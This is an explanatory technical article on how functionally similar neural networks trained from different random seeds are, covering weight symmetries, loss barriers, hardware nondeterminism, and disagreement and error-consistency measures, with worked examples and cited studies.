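# How functionally similar independently trained neural networks turn out to be

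## What two training runs share, and what "the same model" can mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Developers train it by starting from random weights and changing them in small steps until the function does well on a set of examples. Repeating the training from a new random start produces a second network with different weights and usually almost the same test accuracy. How much else the two networks have in common is less obvious. Their functional similarity is how closely their outputs match on a stated set of inputs. They can also be compared by what happens inside them as they produce those outputs.

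### From weights to a function

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes a network as a chain of functions, called layers, each of which takes a list of numbers (a vector) and produces another vector for the next layer. Each number in the new vector comes from one unit, or neuron. The unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, usually adds a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is relu, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers, and the vector a layer produces for an input is that layer's representation of the input. In a classifier, the last layer gives each possible answer a score. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the classifier's answer is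 the option with the highest probability.

Training uses a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, averaged over the examples. Once the data are fixed, the loss depends only on the weights. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, repeatedly takes a small random batch of examples, computes which small change to each weight would lower the loss on that batch, and makes those changes. Many different sets of weights can reach an equally low loss.

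### Runs, seeds and recipes

A training run is one complete execution of this process, and it produces one set of final weights. The recipe is everything somebody chose for the run: the data, the architecture (the number, size and type of layers), the optimiser that computes the steps, and the optimiser's settings.

Anything the recipe does not fix is left to chance. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list as sources of randomness the initial weights, the order of the data, random changes to the examples (such as flipping a photograph left to right), random operations inside the network (such as dropout, which switches off some units during training), and small irregularities in the low-level arithmetic. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, follow earlier work in separating the algorithm's own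 randomness from randomness added by the implementation, such as floating-point rounding.

A computer draws its random numbers from a generator that is in fact deterministic, and the seed is the number that starts the generator. The same seed brings back the same "random" choices. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) uses three seeds, one each for the initial weights, the data order and the alterations, and with all three fixed its repeated runs produce the same network every time. (That depends on the hardware: *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports some disagreement between runs even after its experimenters had fixed every other source of randomness.)

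The PolyPythias are a family of small language models whose training runs differ only in seed at each model size. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine new runs to an existing one at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. All ten runs at each size used the same text, code and settings, and only the initial weights and the make-up of the batches changed. Two models from different companies also differ in recipe, so a difference between them could come from the recipe or the seed.

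Independently trained networks start from separate random weights, and no weights or outputs pass from one to the other. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) made two copies of one network and trained each with the data in a different order. Those two runs are not independent, because the copies share a starting point.

### Why raw weights are a poor guide

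The obvious way to compare two networks is to compare their weights, and it fails even for very small ones. Take a network with one input x, two hidden units and no biases, which computes the absolute value of x:

|x| = relu(x) + relu(−x)

One unit responds to positive inputs and the other to negative inputs. The hidden representation of 3 is (3, 0), and that of −2 is (0, 2). We can describe the whole network by listing its two incoming weights followed by its two outgoing weights, (1, −1, 1, 1).

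Swapping the units changes the weights to (−1, 1, 1, 1) and the representation of 3 to (0, 3), but the output is still |x| for every x. The straight-line distance between the two sets of weights is about 2.8. Each set is closer to all-zero weights, at a distance of 2, even though a network with all-zero weights outputs 0 for every input.

This is permutation symmetry: reordering hidden units, together with their connections, leaves the function unchanged. For a layer with incoming weights W₁ and outgoing weights W₂, and any reordering P, the rule reads

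W₂Pᵀ relu(PW₁x) = W₂ relu(W₁x).

It holds because relu acts on each unit separately, so P can move outside the brackets, where Pᵀ undoes it. A layer of d units has d! orderings (*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, 2026), a number that grows very quickly with d. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10^55109 equivalent orderings for ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, compared with about 10^82 atoms in the observable universe.

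Nothing makes separate runs settle on the same ordering of their units. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual random initial weights favour no ordering, and that shuffling the units before training leaves them shuffled in the same way afterwards.

Rescaling is a second symmetry. Since relu(cz) equals c·relu(z) for any positive c, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the function unchanged. The formula 100·relu(0.01x) + relu(−x) is still |x|, with weights (0.01, −1, 100, 1). Every relu unit can be rescaled this way, so two networks can compute the same function with weights that are arbitrarily far apart. *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues, 2021) argues that rescaling matters less in practice, because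 gradient descent tends to balance the sizes of the weights and so pushes separate runs towards similar scalings. Gradient descent has no such preference among orderings of the units.

Swapping and rescaling don't always cover every way in which different weights can give the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the cases where they do and gives a simple one where they don't. A single unit relu(ax + b) outputs 0 for every x when a and b are both 0, and also when a is 0 and b is −1, but no rescaling turns one pair into the other. So two networks may compute the same function even if these operations fail to match them.

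### The loss barrier

A more informative test looks at the weights that lie between two networks. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be two sets of weights for the same architecture and L the loss. Mixing them in proportions α and 1 − α gives a new set of weights, and hence a new network, for each α between 0 and 1. Entezari and colleagues define the loss barrier as

B(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of { L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − [αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)] }.

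In words, it is the largest amount by which the loss at any point on the straight line between the two networks exceeds the weighted average of the two networks' own losses.

The two versions of |x| have a large barrier between them. The midpoint of (1, −1, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1, 1) is (0, 0, 1, 1), a network that outputs 0 for every input. With squared error as the loss, and inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the loss is 0 at both ends and 1/3 in the middle, so the barrier is 1/3. Swapping the units of one network back removes the barrier. A high barrier between two raw sets of weights may therefore reflect only a different ordering of the units.

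Frankle and colleagues call two networks linearly mode connected when the barrier is close to zero. In their experiments, they counted a rise in error of less than two percentage points as no barrier. Their formula subtracts the plain mean of the two end values instead of the weighted average, which can change the result when the end values differ. If the loss climbs evenly from 0.2 to 0.4 along the line, the plain mean gives a barrier of 0.1 and the weighted average gives none.

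### Six senses of "the same"

Someone who calls two trained networks the same model could mean any of these:

- equal accuracy: both get the same share of a test set right;
- equal answers: both give the same answer to each input;
- equal output probabilities: both give each possible answer the same probability;
- representations equal up to a simple map: a reordering, rotation or other simple transformation turns one network's internal vectors into the other's;
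- weights equal up to symmetry: reordering and rescaling units turns one set of weights into the other;
- equal behaviour on unfamiliar inputs: the likeness extends to inputs that differ systematically from the training data.

Accuracy is the easiest to check and the least informative. If two models each answer nine out of ten questions correctly, but one misses question 3 and the other misses question 7, they disagree on a fifth of the test. Two models with the same error rate e, where e is at most one half, can disagree on anywhere from none of the inputs to a fraction 2e of them. Real networks fall well inside that range. Summers and Dinneen trained 100 small image classifiers that differed in all their sources of randomness. Accuracy was about 90%, with a standard deviation of only 0.26 percentage points, but an average pair disagreed on 10.7% of the test images. In language models, Van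 der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but agreement on individual multiple-choice answers was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Two models can give the same answer with different probabilities. One classifier may label a photograph "cat" with a probability of 51% and another with 99%, which matters if the system sends doubtful cases to a human. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares models' full probability distributions over the next token (a word or part of a word) using Kullback–Leibler divergence. This measure takes the logarithm of the ratio of the first model's probability to the second's for each possible token, then averages these logarithms, weighted by the first model's probabilities. The result is zero only when the two distributions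 are identical.

Internal representations take more care to compare than outputs. Output 4 of a classifier stands for the same class in every run, but hidden unit 4 has no fixed meaning, as the two versions of |x| show. Researchers therefore have to specify which transformations their comparison ignores. Klabunde and colleagues warn against ignoring the same transformations when comparing outputs, because a measure that ignores reordering would treat two models as equivalent even if they gave 100% probability to different classes.

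Two models with identical outputs must, under certain conditions, have closely related representations, but two models with nearly identical outputs need not. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies models that score each class by taking the dot product of the input's final representation and a vector for that class. If two such models give identical probabilities for every input, and their class vectors are varied enough to span the whole space, then an invertible linear map connects their final representations. Near-equality gives no such guarantee. Suppose the class vectors in both models are very long, so that each model puts almost all its probability on a single class, but the classes are arranged differently, with cats next to dogs in one model and next to trucks in the other. Both models still put nearly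 100% on the same answers, so the divergence between their outputs can be arbitrarily small, yet for some rearrangements no linear map connects their representations. The paper also reports markedly dissimilar representations in some trained image classifiers that performed about equally well.

Inferring a difference in representations from a difference in outputs is safer than the reverse. Klabunde and colleagues observe that when two networks' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference.

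If two networks' weights match exactly up to reordering and rescaling, the networks give identical outputs on every possible input. A low loss barrier between two networks is a weaker finding because it concerns only the loss, and the networks may still get different questions wrong.

Two networks that agree on familiar inputs can differ on unfamiliar ones. Suppose the training data for the |x| task had contained only positive numbers. A network that computes only relu(x) and one that computes |x| would both fit the data perfectly, and no test on positive numbers could tell them apart, but at x = −2 the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 2. This situation, in which the training data and test score leave several different functions equally good, is called underspecification. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports a real case with six seeds of one speech-recognition recipe. Their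 word error rates spanned 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from LibriSpeech, the familiar dataset, but 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection.

### Which sense a given use needs

A company that replaces a deployed model with a retrained one needs both models to give the same answers on the inputs its users send, because individual customers' results can change even when overall accuracy doesn't. If a later step depends on the model's confidence, the probabilities must match too. If users send inputs the training data didn't cover, the match must extend to those inputs.

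Averaging the weights of two models works only when the barrier between them is low, because the average is the midpoint of the line between them. The two versions of |x| agree on every input, but averaging their weights gives a network that always outputs zero.

Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work inside, usually examine one trained network and hope that what they find holds for others. Identical outputs don't justify that generalization, for the reason Nielsen and colleagues give. The networks' representations must also be the same up to a stated map, and that map limits how the finding can be worded. For example, both versions of |x| have a unit that responds to negative inputs, but it is unit 2 in only one of them, so a finding meant to cover both can refer to "some unit" but not to "unit 2".

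Tracing a model to the run that produced it requires a run fingerprint, a measurable trait that distinguishes that run even from others with the same recipe. Traits that all the runs share are useless for this purpose.

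## Choosing the runs to compare and measuring the noise

Explaining a difference between two trained networks requires knowing what differed in their training. If the runs used different initial weights, data orders and hardware, any of these could be the cause.

### Which factor to vary

The basic design changes one factor and holds the others fixed. Summers and Dinneen gave separate seeds to the initial weights, the data order, and the random alterations to the images. To study initial weights, they trained 100 networks with different weight seeds and everything else fixed, and they studied the other two factors the same way. They also isolated the effect of rounding irregularities in cuDNN, a library of low-level routines for the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most neural network training. These irregularities have no seed, so the researchers could only switch them on or off.

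The networks classified photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. When only one factor varied, an average pair of networks disagreed on 10.5% to 10.7% of the test images, whichever factor it was. Runs that differed in every factor disagreed on 10.7%, so the effects did not add up. Completely new initial weights made about as much difference as rounding.

This design holds the other factors at one arbitrary setting, so the result might not hold at other settings. To address this, *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2024) repeats the whole experiment with the fixed factors at new values and compares the resulting spread with the spread when everything varies.

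Other experiments have ranked the factors differently. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, networks that shared neither initial weights nor data order disagreed on 7.96% of CIFAR-10 test images. Sharing only the data order gave 7.87%, but sharing the initial weights lowered disagreement to 5.74%. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* cites another study in which data order mattered more than initial weights, and reports that the Summers and Dinneen result depends on training length. There seems to be no general ranking, so experimenters have to measure each factor's effect for their own training recipe.

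Varying all the random factors together is the right choice for predicting what happens when a developer retrains a model from scratch. Comparing training recipes requires several seeds per recipe, to separate the recipe's effect from the seed's.

### How many runs

R runs give R(R − 1)/2 pairs, so 5 runs give 10 pairs and 100 runs give 4,950. Each network belongs to R − 1 of these pairs, so they carry less information than the same number of pairs with no networks in common.

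A few runs are enough to estimate an average disagreement rate. The figure of 7.96% above comes from only five runs, with an uncertainty of 0.22 percentage points. Estimating how widely results spread across runs takes more of them. If the results follow a bell curve, the relative uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from R runs is about 1/√(2(R − 1)), which is 35% for 5 runs and 7% for 100.

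Extra runs cannot make up for a small test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* scored 60,000 runs of one long training recipe separately on two halves of the CIFAR-10 test set. The quarter of the networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 percentage points more accurate than average on the other. Most of the variation in accuracy between seeds therefore came from the particular images in the test set, and picking the "best" seed would have gained almost nothing. This applies only to total accuracy. The networks do disagree about individual images, and a larger test set would not remove that disagreement.

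### How little it takes to separate two runs

Summers and Dinneen also looked for the smallest change that would make two runs diverge. They altered a single initial weight by the smallest amount the computer's number format allows, such as from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, and kept everything else the same. After one epoch (a full pass through the training data), the two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points. The gap was 2.33 points after two epochs and 10.42 after three. Both networks finished at about 90% accuracy.

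Across 100 runs that differed only by such a change, pairs of networks disagreed on an average of 10.6% of the test images, almost as many as when their initial weights were entirely different. This explains why all the factors had similar effects, because even a slight change to the weights starts the same divergence.

The effect of a one-bit change depends on the network and the task. Linear models, which have no hidden layers, did not diverge, and one-bit changes altered none of their predictions. Adding one hidden layer brought the instability back. On MNIST, an easy collection of handwritten digits, the one-bit change produced 0.30% disagreement, compared with 0.56% when everything varied.

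### Copying a partly trained network

Runs that diverge so easily at the start might still reach a common outcome later. Frankle and colleagues tested this by training one network for k steps, making two copies, and training each to the end with its own data order and image alterations. They then measured the barrier in error between the two final networks. They repeated this for many values of k, averaging over three initial networks and three runs from each.

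When k was 0, the copies shared only their initial weights. For all but the smallest network, error on the line between them rose to the level of random guessing. This rise in error shrank as k grew, and once k was large enough, the copies stayed linearly connected. On CIFAR-10, this happened when k reached 3% of training for ResNet-20 and 1.5% for VGG-16. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it happened at 20% for ResNet-50 and 16% for Inception-v3.

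Copies made later also have less time to diverge, which might have explained the result. To check this, Frankle and colleagues trained later copies of the two CIFAR-10 networks for the full length of a normal run after copying. The barriers were indistinguishable from those measured before.

The connected copies were still different networks. ResNet-20 copies made at the 3% point ended up more than half as far apart as the network travels over all of training. They also disagreed on about as many test images as copies made at the start, and the number of disagreements showed no relation to the barrier. Similarly, Summers and Dinneen found that accuracy varied nearly as much between runs when they introduced randomness only after 50 of 500 epochs as when they introduced it at the start.

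### Disturbing one copy

Training the copies on different data orders disturbs them at every remaining step, so this method cannot show how much a single disturbance matters. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 up to a chosen time, copied it, and added a small change to the weights of one copy. They then trained both copies on the same data in the same order, with deterministic arithmetic. Without the change, the copies finished identical, so only the change could have caused a final difference.

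The experimenters expressed the size of each change relative to the scale of the initial weights. They compared the final networks in four ways:

- the straight-line distance between their weights;
- the barrier in training loss between them;
- the same barrier after permutation alignment, which reorders one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible;
- an angle based on CKA, a score for how similarly two representations arrange the same inputs, with 0 for a perfect match and π/2 for no similarity.

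At the start of training, a 0.01% change produced a large barrier, and so did a change to a single weight. The same changes had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training, at about step 125 of 25,000. Halfway through, only changes of about 10% produced any barrier.

Permutation alignment did not lower the barriers. If the copies had found the same solution with their units in a different order, alignment should have removed the barriers, as swapping the units does for the two versions of |x|. Kwok and colleagues take this as evidence that the copies had learned different functions, though it isn't proof, because the alignment method can miss the best ordering. The CKA angle supports the same conclusion. It was larger for earlier and bigger changes, rose with the barrier, and stayed above zero even for copies with no barrier between them.

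Weight distance also rose with the barrier in these image classifiers. Training was less sensitive with a wider, shallower network and with a slower increase in step size at the start. Even together, these changes did not eliminate the barriers that followed a change to the initial weights.

### Why a shared seed need not give a shared model

Kwok and colleagues had to make their arithmetic deterministic because ordinary training often isn't. A computer stores each number to a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, (1 + 0.004) + 0.004 gives 1.00, because rounding removes each small term, while 1 + (0.004 + 0.004) gives 1.01. A GPU splits a long sum into many parts and may combine them in a different order each time.

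*OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a language model whose training outsiders can audit, distinguishes determinism (the same result every time on one machine) from bitwise reproducibility (exactly the same result on different machines). A deterministic run can still give a different result on another model of GPU.

Rounding differences, like the one-bit change, are tiny but can lead to different trained networks. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, runs with the same initial weights and data order produced identical networks on CPUs. On GPUs, the weights diverged within 100 steps and the final networks disagreed on 3.7% of test images. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) reports that, on GPUs, the standard deviation of accuracy with fixed seeds was about 74% of its value with different seeds. Coakley and Gundersen cite an earlier study in which such implementation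 effects changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9% and accuracy on a single class by up to 52.4%.

The same seed can even produce different random numbers on different GPUs. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports a test of one seed with the same software on five GPU models. All five produced the same random integers for lists of up to 40,960 numbers, but at 40,961 an older GPU's output differed from the others.

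Engineers can remove these differences, but doing so can slow computation. When Summers and Dinneen made cuDNN deterministic, its operations ran about 15% slower. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the training system of DeepSeek-V4, a large language model, is deterministic from end to end. OPEN-1B comes with software that can audit any step of its main training run on several kinds of GPU and CPU. Anyone who relies on a shared seed should check that it produces identical runs by starting the run twice and comparing the weights bit for bit after a few hundred steps.

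### Fine-tuned copies of one network

Many models in use are made by fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained network further on a new task. Fine-tuned copies of one network start from the same learned weights, and they can be far more alike than independently trained networks.

Kwok and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned two copies on CIFAR-10 after disturbing one of them. When the network was well trained and the disturbance was at most 1%, the barrier between the copies rounded to 0.00. Their weights still ended up about 40 units apart, and the size of the disturbance hardly mattered. In one set of runs, the distance was 39.4 after a disturbance of 0.001% and 40.4 after one of 1%.

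Barriers were less predictable for fine-tuned language models. They had little or no relation to weight distance, and more pretraining did not always lower them. On two of BERT's five text-classification tasks, the most heavily pretrained version had the largest barriers.

In another case, separate seeds led to almost the same function. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026) adapted Qwen3-Omni, a large model that processes video, sound and text, to predict brain-scan responses in people watching films. They kept the pretrained weights fixed and trained adapters, pairs of small matrices A and B whose product BA is added to an existing weight matrix. They then compared adapters from 15 seeds, which gives 105 pairs of seeds.

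The weight changes from different seeds were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.026 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Yet the changes they caused in the model's representations had a cosine similarity of 0.860 at the layer used for prediction, and the resulting changes in the predictions correlated at 0.934. These figures compare changes from the pretrained model, so that model's own output does not inflate them. Combining one seed's adapter with the final prediction layer trained alongside another seed's adapter lowered the score by only 0.0012, from about 0.32.

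Ying and colleagues attribute the low similarity of the weights to how the adapters are built. Matrix A starts out random and changes little in training, which confines each product BA to a largely random set of directions, whatever function the adapter learns. All 15 adapters modified the same pretrained network, so their agreement does not show that independently trained networks would agree as closely.

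### Setting the noise floor

Part of any measured difference may come from the measurement itself. To find out how much, an experimenter can measure one model twice and compare the results as if they came from two models. This gives a noise floor, the difference to expect even between identical models.

The noise floor can be above zero even when the weights are identical. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes how one language model, given the same prompt and always choosing the most probable token, can write different text on different GPUs or when it processes a different number of requests at once. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) adds that token probabilities can vary even when the text does not, so comparing probabilities can reveal noise that comparing text misses.

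A repeat run used to measure noise has to vary whatever will vary in the real comparison. When Ying and colleagues passed the same film clip through their model twice, the representations had a cosine similarity of 1.0000. When they cut the end off the clip the second time, the similarity of the sound representations over the shared part fell to about 0.96. The difference was largest at the start of the clip, far from the cut. They attribute it mainly to rounding that depends on input length. Repeat runs with clips of equal length would have put the noise floor at zero.

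Comparing recipes requires a higher noise floor, which is the difference between seeds of one recipe. Suppose two seeds of recipe A disagree on 10.7% of inputs, and a network from A disagrees with one from B on 11%. Almost all of that 11% would have appeared without changing the recipe. Ying and colleagues applied this reasoning to scores. They trained one method with 15 seeds and treated score differences of less than 0.00077 between methods as too small to tell the methods apart.

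Noise affects correlations in a predictable way, so an experimenter can correct for it. Suppose each model receives a score on each of several hundred questions, and each score is a stable value plus random noise. If the noise is independent between the models, it makes each model's scores more spread out without making the two sets vary together, and this lowers the correlation. A model's reliability, ρ, is the share of the variance in its scores that is stable. The correlation between two repeated measurements of the same model estimates it. The correction is

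corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(ρ₁ρ₂).

If the observed correlation is 0.72 and both reliabilities are 0.90, the corrected correlation is 0.72/0.90 = 0.80. Noise explains only part of the shortfall from 1, because two models with identical stable scores would still have reached 0.90.

Ying and colleagues applied the correction to two maps, from different datasets, of where in the brain their adapter improved predictions. The maps had reliabilities of 0.891 and 0.940, so the correction raised their correlation only from 0.620 to 0.677, which means most of the mismatch between them was not due to noise.

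The correction overstates similarity when the noise is not independent, for example when one erratic grader makes the same mistakes on both models' answers. It also becomes unstable at low reliabilities. For example, an observed correlation of 0.50 with reliabilities of 0.40 and 0.50 gives a corrected value of 1.12, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. The only real remedy is to take more measurements.

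The corrected value also depends on how the reliabilities are estimated. Estimating them from repeated measurements of one model corrects only for measurement noise. Estimating them from correlations between seeds of the same recipe also corrects for differences between seeds, so the corrected value compares recipes rather than individual networks. A value near 1 would then mean that two recipes differ no more than seeds of the same recipe do, even if every pair of networks still disagreed on many inputs.

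## Comparing answers on familiar data

The most direct way to compare two networks is to give both the same inputs and see whether their answers match. The result depends on the inputs, and it is easiest to interpret when they come from the same source as the training data, as with the images in an ordinary test set.

### Scoring a pair of models

Disagreement, or churn, is the share of inputs on which two models give different answers. Computing it doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so a company can measure it on its own users' inputs before replacing a model. It is the right measure for that decision because it is the share of answers the replacement would change.

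The disagreement rate is less useful for comparing pairs of models when one pair is more accurate than the other. Two models' disagreement rate can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Disagreement of 3% is therefore remarkably low for two models that each get 20% of inputs wrong, but not for two that each get 2% wrong.

Cohen's kappa, a statistic from the social sciences, allows for this by subtracting the matches to expect by chance:

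κ = (observed match rate − chance match rate) / (1 − chance match rate)

A kappa of 0 means that two models match as often as chance predicts, and 1 means that they always match. Negative values mean that they match less often than chance predicts.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, apply kappa to errors and call the result error consistency. They mark each answer right or wrong, and count a match when both models are right or both are wrong. If the models have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the chance match rate is

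p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

If two classifiers are each 90% accurate, by chance both would be right on 81% of inputs and both wrong on 1%, a match rate of 82%. If they actually match on 94%, their error consistency, measured by kappa, is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.12/0.18, or 0.67. Both are then wrong on 7% of inputs, seven times the rate expected by chance. Error consistency is the measure to use when a second model is supposed to catch the first one's mistakes, since a backup that fails on the same inputs is of little help.

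The models' accuracies limit the values kappa can take. Two classifiers with 90% accuracy can't have a kappa below −0.11, because exactly one of them is right on at most 20% of inputs. Unequal accuracies lower the maximum. If one model is 95% accurate and the other 85%, kappa can't exceed 0.46, even when the worse model also fails on every input the better one gets wrong. Kappa is also noisy on small test sets. On 160 images, two models with unrelated errors can easily have a kappa of 0.15 by chance.

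Researchers also apply kappa to the answers themselves, rather than to whether each answer is correct, and this gives a different number. Suppose two models take a four-option test on which every option is equally common. Both are 90% accurate and their errors are unrelated, so their error consistency is 0. They still give the same answer to about 81% of questions, mostly because both are usually right. They would agree on 25% by chance, so the kappa of their answers is about 0.75. A reported kappa is therefore ambiguous unless the report specifies which version was used.

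Error consistency also ignores which wrong answer a model gives. If one classifier calls a cat a dog and another calls it a truck, this counts as a match because both are wrong. Another measure accounts for the difference by tracking how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Shared wrong answers matter when several models vote or when one model grades another, because they can then be accepted as correct.

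The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the models' probabilities, so unlike these measures, it can distinguish a 51% "cat" from a 99% one. If "dog" is the only alternative, the divergence is 1.57 from the less confident model to the more confident one and 0.62 in the other direction (using natural logarithms). The order of the models therefore matters unless the experimenter averages over both directions. Divergence is the right choice when a later step uses the probabilities, or when a language model draws its next token at random from them.

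Some researchers have instead correlated the probabilities that two language models give to the tokens of a real text. Fehlauer and colleagues describe two cases in which this correlation is misleading. Untrained models give all tokens nearly equal probabilities, so two of them have almost identical outputs, but their correlation is near 0 because the tiny deviations are random. Two models that rank tokens identically by overall frequency, but with different degrees of confidence, have a correlation near 1 although their probabilities differ. Divergence measures both cases correctly, but it requires models that share a tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens.

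### What a new seed changes in image classifiers

*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* measured disagreement on five image collections, using ten runs of one recipe for each. It also gives the disagreement rate separately for images that a model gets right and those it gets wrong. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, iNaturalist contains photographs of plants and animals, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

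| Images | Test error | Disagreement | Disagreement where one given model is right | Disagreement where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.0% | 5.7% | 2.6% | 53.8% |
| SVHN | 12.8% | 14.3% | 5.9% | 70.4% |
| ImageNet | 24.0% | 15.2% | 5.9% | 44.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.7% | 26.8% | 11.4% | 68.8% |
| iNaturalist | 39.0% | 27.0% | 9.5% | 54.3% |

A CIFAR-10 network's correct answers are more stable across training runs than its wrong ones. When the network classifies an image correctly, a second training run changes the answer only one time in 38, compared with more than half the time when the network is wrong.

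These figures also show that two runs of one recipe share far more errors than chance predicts, though each also makes many of its own. On CIFAR-10, exactly one of two networks is right on about 4.9% of images, so their error consistency is about 0.57. Both are wrong on about 3.6% of images, and on roughly 78% of those they give the same wrong answer. Guessing randomly among the nine wrong answers would give 11%. On ImageNet, error consistency is higher, at about 0.76.

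Two networks may disagree because of a near-tie. If a network gives its top two answers 51% and 49%, a shift of just over one percentage point reverses them. To see whether probabilities differed more generally, the experimenters divided each network's probabilities by its largest one, so that the top answer always scored 1, and took half the total difference between the two sets of scores. The average was 6.4% on CIFAR-10 but 35.0% on ImageNet, where it was more than twice the rate at which answers differed. Networks that give the same answer on ImageNet can therefore differ widely in confidence. The average covers all images, so it doesn't show how many of the disagreements were near-ties.

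The same experimenters reduced disagreement by training two networks side by side, with a penalty whenever their output probabilities differed, and then keeping one of them. Between networks kept from separate runs of this procedure, disagreement fell from 5.7% to 4.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 15.2% to 11.5% on ImageNet. Accuracy rose slightly, but each kept network took twice as much computation to train.

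### How accuracy stays stable while answers change

In a hypothetical test set of 10,000 images, every run gets 8,900 right and 100 wrong, and has an even chance of getting each of the remaining 1,000 right. Average accuracy is 94%. The number of right answers varies between runs with a standard deviation of only about 16 images, or 0.16 percentage points, because the lucky and unlucky outcomes nearly cancel. Yet when two runs are compared, one is right and the other wrong on about 500 images, or 5% of the test set.

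The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get image i wrong, and suppose that a run's errors on different images are independent. Two runs then differ in whether they are right on image i with probability 2εᵢ(1 − εᵢ). If D is the average of this probability over a test set of n images, then

standard deviation of accuracy = √(D/2n).

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* used its 60,000 runs of a long CIFAR-10 recipe to test the assumption that a network's errors on different images are independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks got one image right and 60.7% got another right. If the two results were independent, 21.97% would have got both right, and 21.83% did. Over the whole test set, independence would give a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.145 percentage points, and the measured value was 0.149.

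The small excess over the prediction reveals how much the networks differ in true accuracy, meaning their accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images:

variance of true accuracy ≈ variance of test accuracy − variance predicted by independence.

For these runs, the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.033 points, less than a quarter of the spread on the test set. It was almost the same, 0.034 points, for a thousand ImageNet networks. So on familiar data, a standard training recipe produces networks that are nearly equal in quality but misclassify partly different images.

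Some training recipes do produce runs of unequal quality. When the CIFAR-10 runs lasted 4 epochs instead of 64, the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.52 points. The experimenters also fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT, a thousand times each, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. The standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one, whose fine-tuning is known to be unstable. Trying several seeds and keeping the best is therefore worthwhile for the larger model but makes almost no difference for the smaller one.

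### Estimating test error from disagreement

In three rows of the table above, disagreement is close to test error. On CIFAR-100 the two are almost identical, at 26.8% and 26.7%. Two networks with that error rate could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 53% of images, so the match doesn't follow from the definitions.

Nakkiran and Bansal reported the pattern in 2020 for pairs of networks with separate training sets. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that it nearly holds even when both networks learn from the same images and differ only in seed. They trained many variants of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, changing settings such as width and batch size. Test error was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement between two networks that shared training data, and 0.9 to 1 times the disagreement between two that learned from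 separate halves of the data. Disagreement also tracked small differences in error between variants.

A developer can estimate test error from unlabelled images by training two networks with the same recipe and running both on the images. The estimate is the share of images on which the two networks disagree.

Jiang and colleagues also proved that the two quantities are equal on average if the true labels are distributed like the runs' answers. Suppose that 70% of runs call each image in a certain group a cat and 30% call it a dog. Two runs chosen at random disagree on such an image with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. If 70% of these images really are cats and the rest are dogs, a randomly chosen run is also wrong 42% of the time, because it answers "dog" for a cat with probability 0.3 × 0.7 and "cat" for a dog with probability 0.7 × 0.3.

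The condition, which statisticians call calibration, is that at every level of agreement, the share of runs giving an answer equals the share of cases in which that answer is correct. If only half of the images in the example were cats, disagreement would still be 42% but error would be 50%. When the runs agree with one another more often than they are right, disagreement underestimates error.

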